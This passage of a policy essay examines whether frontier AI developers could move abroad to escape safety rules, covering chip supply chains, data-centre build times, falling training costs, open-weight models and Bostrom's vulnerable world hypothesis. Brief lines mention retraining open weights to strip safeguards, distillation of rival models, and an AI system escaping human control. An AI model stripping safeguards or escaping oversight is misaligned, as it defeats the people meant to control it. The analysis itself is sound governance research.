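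OpenAI came closer to threatening relocation in 2024, when it opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill but signed a narrower law, SB 53, the next year. OpenAI's warning may have helped weaken the rules, but the veto had several causes, and the company's opposition was only part of a large campaign.

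### How much competition in laxity is there?

Argentina's offer is the clearest documented case of a government trying to attract foreign developers by promising not to regulate AI. Other countries compete hard for data centres and investment, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are competing to have the weakest safety rules.

The evidence that governments are loosening AI rules is stronger for large markets than for small havens. Abiri reports that President Trump has dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American leadership and pressed allies to deregulate. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, according to a critique that Schwab and colleagues summarise. Competition, company lobbying and doubts about the rules themselves have all contributed to these changes, but nobody has measured how much.

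No frontier developer is known to have moved to another country to escape safety rules. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but the move came amid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, not a dispute over safety.

This record is only weakly reassuring, because frontier developers have had little regulation to escape. Neither the United States nor China has banned training more capable models, so nobody has yet seen how developers would respond to a ban.

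## How easily could a frontier AI developer move to another country?

If the United States banned training above some level of capability, a developer that wanted to continue abroad would need chips, electricity, buildings, staff, money and customers there. It would also want to bring its weights, the trained parameters of its existing models. The table gives rough estimates of how long each of these would take to move or replace.

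| Input | Time to move or replace | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Minutes to hours | The company's own security staff, or prosecutors afterwards |
| Staff | Months | Few people, apart from the new country's immigration office |
| Customers | Days, if they can buy online | Their own governments and payment companies |
| Money | Months | The US Treasury and large banks |
| Buildings | About two to three and a half years | Planning authorities in the new country |
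| Power supply | One to five years | Grid operators and the makers of turbines and transformers |
| Advanced chips | Years, and perhaps never if the United States objects | The United States and the countries that make chips |

### How a chip reaches a data centre

At most stages of making an AI chip, only one or a few companies can do the work:

1. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. No other company sells them.
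2. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make processors designed by Nvidia and others. It makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
3. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors.
4. TSMC mounts processors and memory together in one package. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks this packaging as a critical supply in its own right.
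5. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, and cloud companies install them.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. For example, Anthropic could hardly ship the chips out of its largest site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, because Amazon runs the data centre.

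A developer could look for a supplier outside this chain, but the only serious candidate is Chinese. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028.

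### Power and buildings

The New Carlisle data centre can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That capacity made it the largest AI data centre in November 2026. Cooling and other needs would add roughly 20%, for a total of about 1,250 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

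Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a major project takes from approval to running chips. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain takes 34 months and Germany 42. These figures exclude the time needed to find land and get the first permits. A company can avoid the queue for a grid connection by installing its own gas turbines, but large ones now take two to three years or more to be delivered. GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold its output through 2028. Delivery of large transformers takes more than two years in North America, and sometimes five.

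In the Carnegie model, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs about $550 million, which is more than a doubling of its electricity price would cost. A haven that offered cheap power but took three years to connect it would therefore have little appeal for a company in a hurry.

The largest data centers would also get bigger while the company was building. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a copy of New Carlisle that took 24 months to build would have about a fifth of the record capacity when it opened. The sites already under construction suggest slower growth, with the largest expected to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The copy would have a little under half that capacity.

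### Staff, money, customers and weights

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Researchers can move to another country more easily than chips can, and some already have. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, France's best-known AI developer. Moving a whole company against its government's wishes would be harder than a few dozen researchers leaving for Paris.

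Money is harder to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. OpenAI and its partners have budgeted $500 billion for ten gigawatts of data centres, and the cost of each gigawatt, about $50 billion, is more than Honduras's annual GDP. Gulf sovereign wealth funds are one of the few alternatives to American investors.

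Access to customers matters more than where a data centre is built. In the Carnegie model, a data centre in the Emirates is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, while a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data centre's value. If a fall in revenue has a proportional effect, losing about 2% of revenue would cancel the Emirati advantage. A developer that lost the American market by moving would lose far more revenue than that.

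Model weights are the easiest part of a frontier AI developer to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary business connection of ten gigabits per second could send abroad in 27 minutes. The copy would be as capable as the original, but the company would still need chips to run it and far more chips to train its successor.

### Why American companies probably can't leave

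Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the US president could stop a frontier company from leaving, and probably would. To become independent of the US government, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property as well as its headquarters.

Two existing US laws would make a move harder. The Export Administration Regulations cover exports of AI chips, including a company's shipments of its own chips to its own buildings abroad. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president can use both laws without a new vote in Congress, and people who break either can go to prison.

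A secret departure is hard to imagine. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about it. Redwood says a frontier company would also need to move millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Redwood's figure may be too high, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has compute equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, and a newer chip counts as more than one H100. But even half a million chips would take more than a hundred large smuggling runs.

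The company could also abandon its American assets and start again. It would lose its American investors and every bank that wants to do business in the United States, including essentially all the major ones, so paying salaries would become difficult. Chipmakers would probably refuse to supply it too, because they depend on American equipment and software that the US government could withhold. Offshore banks can also be cut off from payments, but an AI company needs chips as well.

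Redwood expects the government to use these powers because a departure would be about as shocking as Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House called dominance in AI a national security imperative. The United States has also pressured allies, for example by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

The argument is weakest for model weights. The emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 American judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Nobody knows whether a court would apply it to model weights. A company that won such a case could take its existing models abroad, but it would still have trouble building the next one.

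Even if Redwood is right, the US government won't necessarily regulate the companies it can keep from leaving. A president who wants to win an AI race might keep developers at home so that they can build AI faster. The same powers could stop a developer from moving somewhere stricter. If Anthropic had wanted to accept Austria's reported offer, the government could have blocked the move even if it would have made the company's AI safer.

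### Chip sales, smuggling and the Gulf

One reply to Redwood is that a government willing to let Nvidia sell chips to China may not be very determined to keep AI at home. Redwood answers that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits away. The government can also stop the sales later, but it would struggle to bring a company back.

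The United States has since tightened its controls on AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting around them by using data centres abroad, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. Singapore is the sort of rich, orderly place that succeeds as a tax haven, but it now needs American permission to get advanced chips, the most important input for frontier AI.

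Smuggling is a better objection. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute and nearly 40% of what OpenAI uses. Some of the chips may have come through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

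Export controls therefore let many chips through. But China's smuggled chips came through many brokers over several years and went to many buyers. A developer moving to a small country would need a similar number in one place, quickly, while American officials were watching it. Smuggling would be more useful to a secret project, or one that needed only a few thousand chips.

Redwood's argument relies on most compute staying in the United States, and the Gulf is a harder case for it because chips arrive there legally. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an American agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Judging by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which ran about 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, that would fill roughly a gigawatt of data centres annually. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have made companies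 keep at least half of their compute at home, but the Trump administration withdrew it.

If the Emirates later let a developer ignore American law, the US government could stop further shipments but could not easily recover the chips already there. Operators usually replace chips and servers every three to six years, so the site would fall behind gradually, and a dangerous project might need only the first year after shipments stopped.

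Host countries also gain power over developers that move there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that local law may let a government demand a company's data or make it change how it operates. Data centres abroad may also be hard to defend. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. Afterwards, war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million for $100 million of cover, nineteen times the previous price, according to one estimate in the Carnegie study.

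### Moving part of the business

A company is more likely to move some of its work than to leave altogether. It can move training more easily than the work of serving customers. Brookings notes that a training run can take place almost anywhere, while data centres used to answer users' questions work best near those users.

An American company could train a model at a site it owned abroad. The company would still be under American law, and the host country's law would apply too, so in principle either government could stop the project. But an American rule would apply to the project only if it covered training by American companies abroad, not just training on American soil.

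Renting is even easier because the developer doesn't have to build anything. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many supercomputers through cloud services, so a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. Chinese companies have trained this way on chips they could not import. The practice was generally legal when Epoch AI made its smuggling estimate in April 2026, and the estimate excludes it.

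A developer can use research offices abroad to move knowledge without moving its computing. Google DeepMind already does much of its work in London under an American parent, and a company could gradually shift more of its research to a permissive country without announcing a move. Redwood thinks even a gradual shift of staff and data centres would provoke the US government, though it would be much harder to tell from ordinary expansion.

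Developers can also split one training run across several sites, but the sites have to keep their copies of the model synchronized. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds and ends with an exchange of two terabytes. The connection would have to carry 1.6 terabits per second. If the sites exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, they would need 3.2 gigabits per second, which is within reach of a commercial line. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that training with infrequent exchanges worked on small models. A rule that applied only to data centres above a certain size might miss a large run spread over several smaller ones.

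### The threat to tax data centres abroad

American companies already build a great deal overseas, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety rules. They need sites near their customers, and some countries require them to process data locally. Building at home is also becoming harder. *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reports that voters in 13 states backed limits on data centres in 52 of 53 ballot measures in 2026. In the Carnegie model, adding a year to American projects would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries studied, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

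In September 2026 Google announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data centre sites. President Trump wrote that he was "not happy" and wanted the company to reconsider, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reported that on 20 November Trump said American companies that built data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", and that his administration would not allow a planned site in Finland.

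Trump admitted that he had not yet told his officials about the tax. According to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026), none of the White House's releases that day set out a policy. There was no sign of a bill or an order in the days that followed.

The threat would be hard to carry out as a tax. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that the Democrats had just won control of Congress. A court had also ruled against Trump's tariffs earlier in the year. Redwood says that ruling doesn't apply to its own argument, because tariffs are taxes, whereas the emergency powers allow outright restrictions. If so, the president could more easily forbid a company to send chips to Finland than tax it for doing so.

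The episode supports Redwood insofar as it shows political will. A president who objects to Google building in a friendly country, even though Google would keep its headquarters in California, would surely object to a company leaving the United States. But the same president had agreed to an enormous campus in Abu Dhabi, so a developer with the right investors and destination might still get permission to move.

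### Ships and satellites

A developer that tried to avoid host governments by computing at sea or in orbit would still need chips from the same suppliers, as Redwood points out for space.

The main problem with putting a data centre at sea is fuel. A ship that powered a gigawatt of equipment by burning natural gas at 50% efficiency would use about 3,500 tonnes a day, so a large gas tanker would have to visit about every three weeks. Seawater would make cooling easier, and building a hull might take less time than getting a city's approval for a building. But computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost, so cheaper premises would save little. Other countries could also shut the ship down by blocking its tankers, whatever flag the ship flew.

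A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about three square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. Heat can leave a satellite only as radiation, so it would also need more than a square kilometre of radiators at room temperature. If the whole system weighed ten kilograms per kilowatt, which is optimistic, its mass would be 10,000 tonnes. Launching it at $1,500 a kilogram would cost $15 billion, on top of the cost of the chips, and repairs would be very difficult.

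Moving to orbit would also offer only a limited escape from national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A small state could register an orbital data centre as Liberia registers foreign-owned ships. But very few countries can launch 10,000 tonnes into orbit, and they could refuse to launch the data centre.

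### What a small state would need

Suppose a state of 800,000 people wanted to host a frontier developer that the United States and its allies opposed. The table compares a training site about the size of New Carlisle with a much smaller site that only runs a copied model. The figures are based on Abilene's ratio of chips to power and a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt.

| Requirement | Training at today's frontier | Running a copied model |
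|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | About 500,000 | About 1,000 |
| Power for computing | About 1,000 megawatts | About 2 megawatts |
| Cost | About $50 billion | About $100 million |
| Time, if suppliers cooperate | Two years or more | Months |
| Could smugglers supply the chips? | Probably not | Yes |

A rich energy exporter such as Qatar could supply the money and gas for the larger site, but it could not make the chips. Half a million of Nvidia's newer chips would equal more than a million H100s, well above the middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The state would therefore need a powerful patron. China is the only country outside the American supply chain that makes AI chips in quantity, and it has too few for itself.

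A host country's best chance would be to acquire chips while it was on good terms with Washington and defect afterwards. This is a more realistic option for the Emirates than for Honduras. Other countries could prevent it by limiting how much compute any one host receives, or by keeping the ability to disable chips remotely.

Almost any government could set up the smaller site. Roatán's grid could supply the two megawatts it needs, and smugglers already move chips in batches larger than 1,000. Each of Nvidia's newer chips has nearly 200 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 11 of them. A thousand chips could run dozens of copies at once, each serving many users.

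## Will falling costs put dangerous capabilities within reach of any jurisdiction?

A small state with 1,000 smuggled chips could run a copied AI model today, but it could not train one at the frontier. That limit may be temporary, because the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls every year. If it falls far enough, the United States and the chipmakers will no longer be able to block others from building a dangerous model.

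### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general version of this worry. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

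Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the alternative history, a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass, and they could not have kept the method secret for long, because physics students would have rediscovered it. He thinks people have avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

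The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or something equally bad. The default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
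- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons |
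| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | Very many people gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Much worse global warming |
| 0 | Everyone acts in good faith, but the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A state that hosts a risky AI project for profit is closest to Type 2a, while one that lets anyone use a dangerous model without supervision adds to the Type 1 risk.

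Bostrom rejects both halting technology and changing people's motives as general solutions. He argues that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to cause devastation, would cut the Type 1 risk by only about 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. If the number could be anything from one to a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the residual removes about a tenth of the dangerous cases.

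The two remaining remedies are preventive policing, which would stop individuals before they act, and global governance, which would stop states from defecting. In the most extreme version of preventive policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious.

### Does the argument rule out many jurisdictions?

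Applied to a politically divided world, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some future technology will make mass destruction cheap.
2. Some of the people able to use it will want to.
3. No defence will keep the damage tolerable.
4. Every jurisdiction must therefore prevent its use almost perfectly.
5. Among many independent jurisdictions, at least one will fail.

Nobody knows whether mass destruction will become cheap, and Bostrom leaves the question open. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis and notes that no ordinary experiment could decide between them, since both concern all possible future technologies. History so far seems to fit the friendly view, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is believed ever to have had one. But experts can overlook a danger until someone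 demonstrates it. Nielsen's example is William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry and was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The number of dangerous people depends on skill as well as motive. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 had the necessary skill, and skill were unrelated to motive, the expected number of skilled people among those 8,000 would be less than one. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would be 80.

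The last two steps are less specific to small jurisdictions than they seem. Even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder, so a world government with today's police would fail too. If the standard is near-perfection, the single-defector calculation suggests that 195 independent countries would be almost as certain to miss it as 10,000. Extra jurisdictions matter more when a government could police the technology but refuses. Bostrom imagines a state that rejects surveillance because its constitution protects privacy, and compares it to a failed state that harbours pirates. At least one such refusal is more likely in a world with thousands of constitutions.

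The authority Bostrom's argument supports is also fairly narrow. It covers acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and disputes between states that could end in devastation. Small jurisdictions could still set their own taxes, schools and building codes. For particular dangers, he suggests lighter measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

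### The danger of the remedy

Many readers object more to the surveillance Bostrom describes than to his vulnerable world hypothesis. A tyrant could use the freedom tags, which are wearable surveillance devices, to crush opposition, and a world government captured by a bad ideology would leave nowhere to escape to. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accuses Bostrom of offering a one-size-fits-all solution. A commenter replied, correctly, that Bostrom discusses these dangers himself and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them.

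Mass surveillance would also make many mistakes, even if it were very accurate. A system that detected 99% of the 8,000 would-be destroyers and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would miss 80 dangerous people and flag 8 million innocent ones, about 1,000 for each plotter it caught. Officers would check the alerts before arresting anyone, but they would still have millions of people to investigate. With the worst technologies, one missed plotter would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

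Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppressive surveillance could radicalise people and enlarge the apocalyptic residual. This is plausible, but his main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel, and he does not measure the effect. He would prefer to map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the black balls. The map could help governments, but it would also show malicious people where to look.

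Nielsen asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and protects ordinary liberty. Bostrom suggests a similar system that no one could use without the consent of several independent bodies. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. Neither has shown that such safeguards would stop a government determined to get around them, so their proposals justify research but do not justify issuing the tags.

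### How fast training costs fall

AI is one potentially dangerous technology whose falling cost can be measured. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better software needed fewer calculations.

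*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses improvement rates of about 1.3-fold a year for hardware and threefold for software. At the software rate, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

The threefold estimate now looks too low. It comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, found a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found a median of about tenfold and a range of twofold to 400-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence from February 2026, also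 puts the rate at about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold.

The table shows what would happen to the cost of a $1 billion training run through software progress alone.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $500 million | $125 million | $31 million |
| Threefold | $333 million | $37 million | $4.1 million |
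| Tenfold | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |

A tenfold fall in cost is the best single estimate for the next year, but extending that rate for five years is risky. If costs fell 50-fold each year, the run would cost about $3 after five years, which is absurd. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so each trend is based on a handful of models, and some models do better on tests than in real work.

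How much falling costs help a newcomer depends partly on where the savings come from. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which a newcomer would have to buy, make or copy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison, replacing an older design with a modern one made training 6.3 times as efficient at a tiny scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. If the study is right, a poor developer gets less out of each discovery than a rich one. Its exact figures are uncertain, because it extrapolates from small experiments to runs at least 100,000 times larger.

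### Why leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, gets better performance for the same money.

Suppose a leading developer spends *k* times as much on training as a smaller rival, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. The rival can match the leader's present model after this many years:

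log *k* / log *r*

If the leader spends $1 billion and the rival $10 million, the rival can match today's model once costs fall a hundredfold. That takes two years if costs fall tenfold a year, or 4.2 years if they fall threefold. By then the leader will have a better model. Leaders are also spending more each year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

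New dangerous capabilities will therefore probably appear first in the largest developers' models, which gives governments a few places to watch and some warning. Pilz and colleagues note that some specialised scientific models are exceptions because they need very little compute. The largest developers' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling.

Someone who wants to cause a disaster only needs a model that is good enough, even if OpenAI has a better one. This differs from selling software, where coming second can ruin a company. Even if the lead at the frontier grows, people who have just acquired an older capability will still have it.

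### Copying instead of training

A small jurisdiction can avoid the cost of training if somebody else publishes a model. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. The gap was larger for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

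These comparisons may understate how far open models lag behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. The comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Even so, a lag of ten months is much shorter than the years it might take a poor developer to train an equivalent model. Users may not need a data centre either, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

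Distillation helps keep the lag short. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In one early case, the copy kept 97% of the original's measured ability with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

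Distillation works better for narrow skills. When developers distilled the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into a very small one, the score on a hard mathematics competition fell from 79.8% to 28.9%, but on an easier mathematics test it fell only from 97.3% to 83.9%. This is bad for safety because a criminal may need only one skill. A frontier developer can limit distillation by watching for suspicious customers or by keeping its best model private. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, which suggests that such limits do not always work.

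Theft would shorten the lag even more. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have the full capability at once, before the developer had released anything.

### Making open-weight releases safer

A developer could try to make an open-weight model less useful to criminals by removing harmful material from its training data. Suppose an old model solves 30% of the tasks on a hacking test. Its successor would solve 90%, but filtering out material about cyberattacks lowers its score to 80%.

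In this invented case, the filter doubles the share of tasks the new model fails, from 10% to 20%. But the model's improvement over the old one only shrinks from 60 percentage points to 50, so hackers lose just a sixth of the gain. A real filter could fall short in the same way, because hacking draws on general skill at programming and reasoning, which developers want to keep.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data can be harder to undo than training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards. If the model never learned the dangerous material, whoever retrains it also has to supply that material. This is easy for hacking, since so much of the material is public. Filtering might work better for knowledge that is scarce and specialised.

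Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies if the filter proves too weak. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only after showing that they can manage the risks. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release, and such a company could base itself in a haven.

### Can defences arrive first?

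The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their strongest models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Suppose a developer needs one month to discover what its new model can do, software companies need two months to fix the flaws it finds, and users take three months to install the fixes. The total is six months, roughly the current open-weight lag in hacking, so any delay would give attackers an opening.

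A fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Better models cannot solve this alone. Software companies also have to deliver updates faster, and a hospital running old equipment may not be able to install them at all.

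Fraud is much easier to defend against than biological attacks, since banks can update their detection systems centrally and tolerate some losses while they improve them. A better model might design a treatment quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker model helped to create. Protections such as cleaner indoor air and disease monitoring would help against any pathogen, but they take longer to build, and governments have to build them before they know which pathogen is coming.

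If an AI system escapes human control, a stronger model may not be a reliable defender, because it could have the same fault. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that defences may not work in every area that needs them. This seems right for biology and loss of control, but too pessimistic for most fraud and some hacking.

### How long chip controls can last

Chip controls can delay a capability's spread only until someone publishes or leaks a model that has it. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by as much as they do now, that could take less than a year. If developers keep the weights secure, the delay can last until a small stock of chips is enough to train an equivalent model. The table assumes that training a frontier model today takes 500,000 advanced chips and that a smuggler could deliver 1,000.

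| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 1,000 chips could train today's frontier model |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 9.0 |
| Threefold | 5.7 |
| Tenfold | 2.7 |

Faster chips would shorten these times, as would accepting a longer training run. A shortage of good data or experienced staff would lengthen them. The catch-up period would also start later for capabilities that do not exist yet. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained on 5 million chips, a developer with 1,000 chips would need another year to catch up at the tenfold rate.

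A ban on very large training runs would probably slow software progress, because developers test many of their ideas in large experiments. But it would also stop them from building stronger models that defenders could use, while developers below the limit kept improving. AI systems that do research could speed up progress both above and below the limit.

Inspectors would therefore have to keep lowering the amount of compute they look for. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell tenfold each year, a rule that at first covered sites with at least 100,000 chips would have to cover those with 10,000 after one year, 1,000 after two and 100 after three. A small company could keep 100 chips in a back room.

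## Can having many jurisdictions make the world safer?

Inspectors searching back rooms for 100 chips would need far more power than inspectors visiting a few dozen giant data centres. A single world authority with that power could misjudge a danger, favour the companies it regulated or become a tyranny, and no outside government would remain to correct it. Many jurisdictions offer insurance against such a failure, and they do so through three separate mechanisms:

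- **Redundancy** limits the damage from a mistake. If one regulator approves a harmful product, people elsewhere stay safe as long as their own regulators refuse it.
- **Policy experiment** helps governments find out what works, because they can try different rules, compare the results and copy the best.
- **Refuge** gives people somewhere to go when their own government fails them.

Having many jurisdictions provides redundancy only if their regulators make different mistakes. Their experiments make the world safer only if it can survive the failures. They offer refuge only if a border is open and the harm has not reached the other side. A closed dictatorship gives refuge to nobody, but its neighbours can still learn from it what to avoid.

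### One regulator or a hundred

Suppose a regulator wrongly permits a dangerous product 5% of the time. With a single world regulator, there is a 5% chance that the product reaches everyone. Now suppose 100 independent regulators each decide for 1% of the world's people, and the product harms only people in the jurisdictions that permit it. The chance that all 100 regulators make the mistake is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹³⁰.

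The average number of victims is the same in both cases, because about five of the 100 regulators will get it wrong. But the chance that more than ten do is only about 1%. If 5% of people suffer, the rest can send help and learn from the mistake, which is much harder if everyone suffers at once.

If the harm spreads worldwide, one regulator's mistake endangers everyone. The chance that at least one of the 100 regulators makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, compared with 5% for the single regulator.

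Real regulators copy one another and rely on the same suppliers and experts. The table shows the results if all 100 regulators sometimes copy a single assessment, which is wrong 5% of the time, and otherwise judge independently. The middle column gives the chance that a local harm reaches everyone, and the right-hand column gives the chance that a harm that spreads does so.

| How often all 100 copy one assessment | All 100 wrongly permit the product | At least one wrongly permits it |
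|---|---|---|
| Never | Almost 0% | 99.4% |
| 20% of the time | 1.0% | 80.5% |
| 50% of the time | 2.5% | 52.2% |
| 90% of the time | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Always | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Copying makes the 100 regulators behave more like one, so they become worse at containing local harms and better at preventing global ones. Even at 90% copying, they are almost three times as likely as a single regulator to let a global harm through.

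If a project instead needed approval from three independent regulators, the chance that all three wrongly approved it would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if each also wrongly rejected 5% of safe projects, together they would block about 14% of them. Having several regulators can therefore protect against global harms too, but only if a refusal by any one of them binds everyone.

### Thalidomide in the United States

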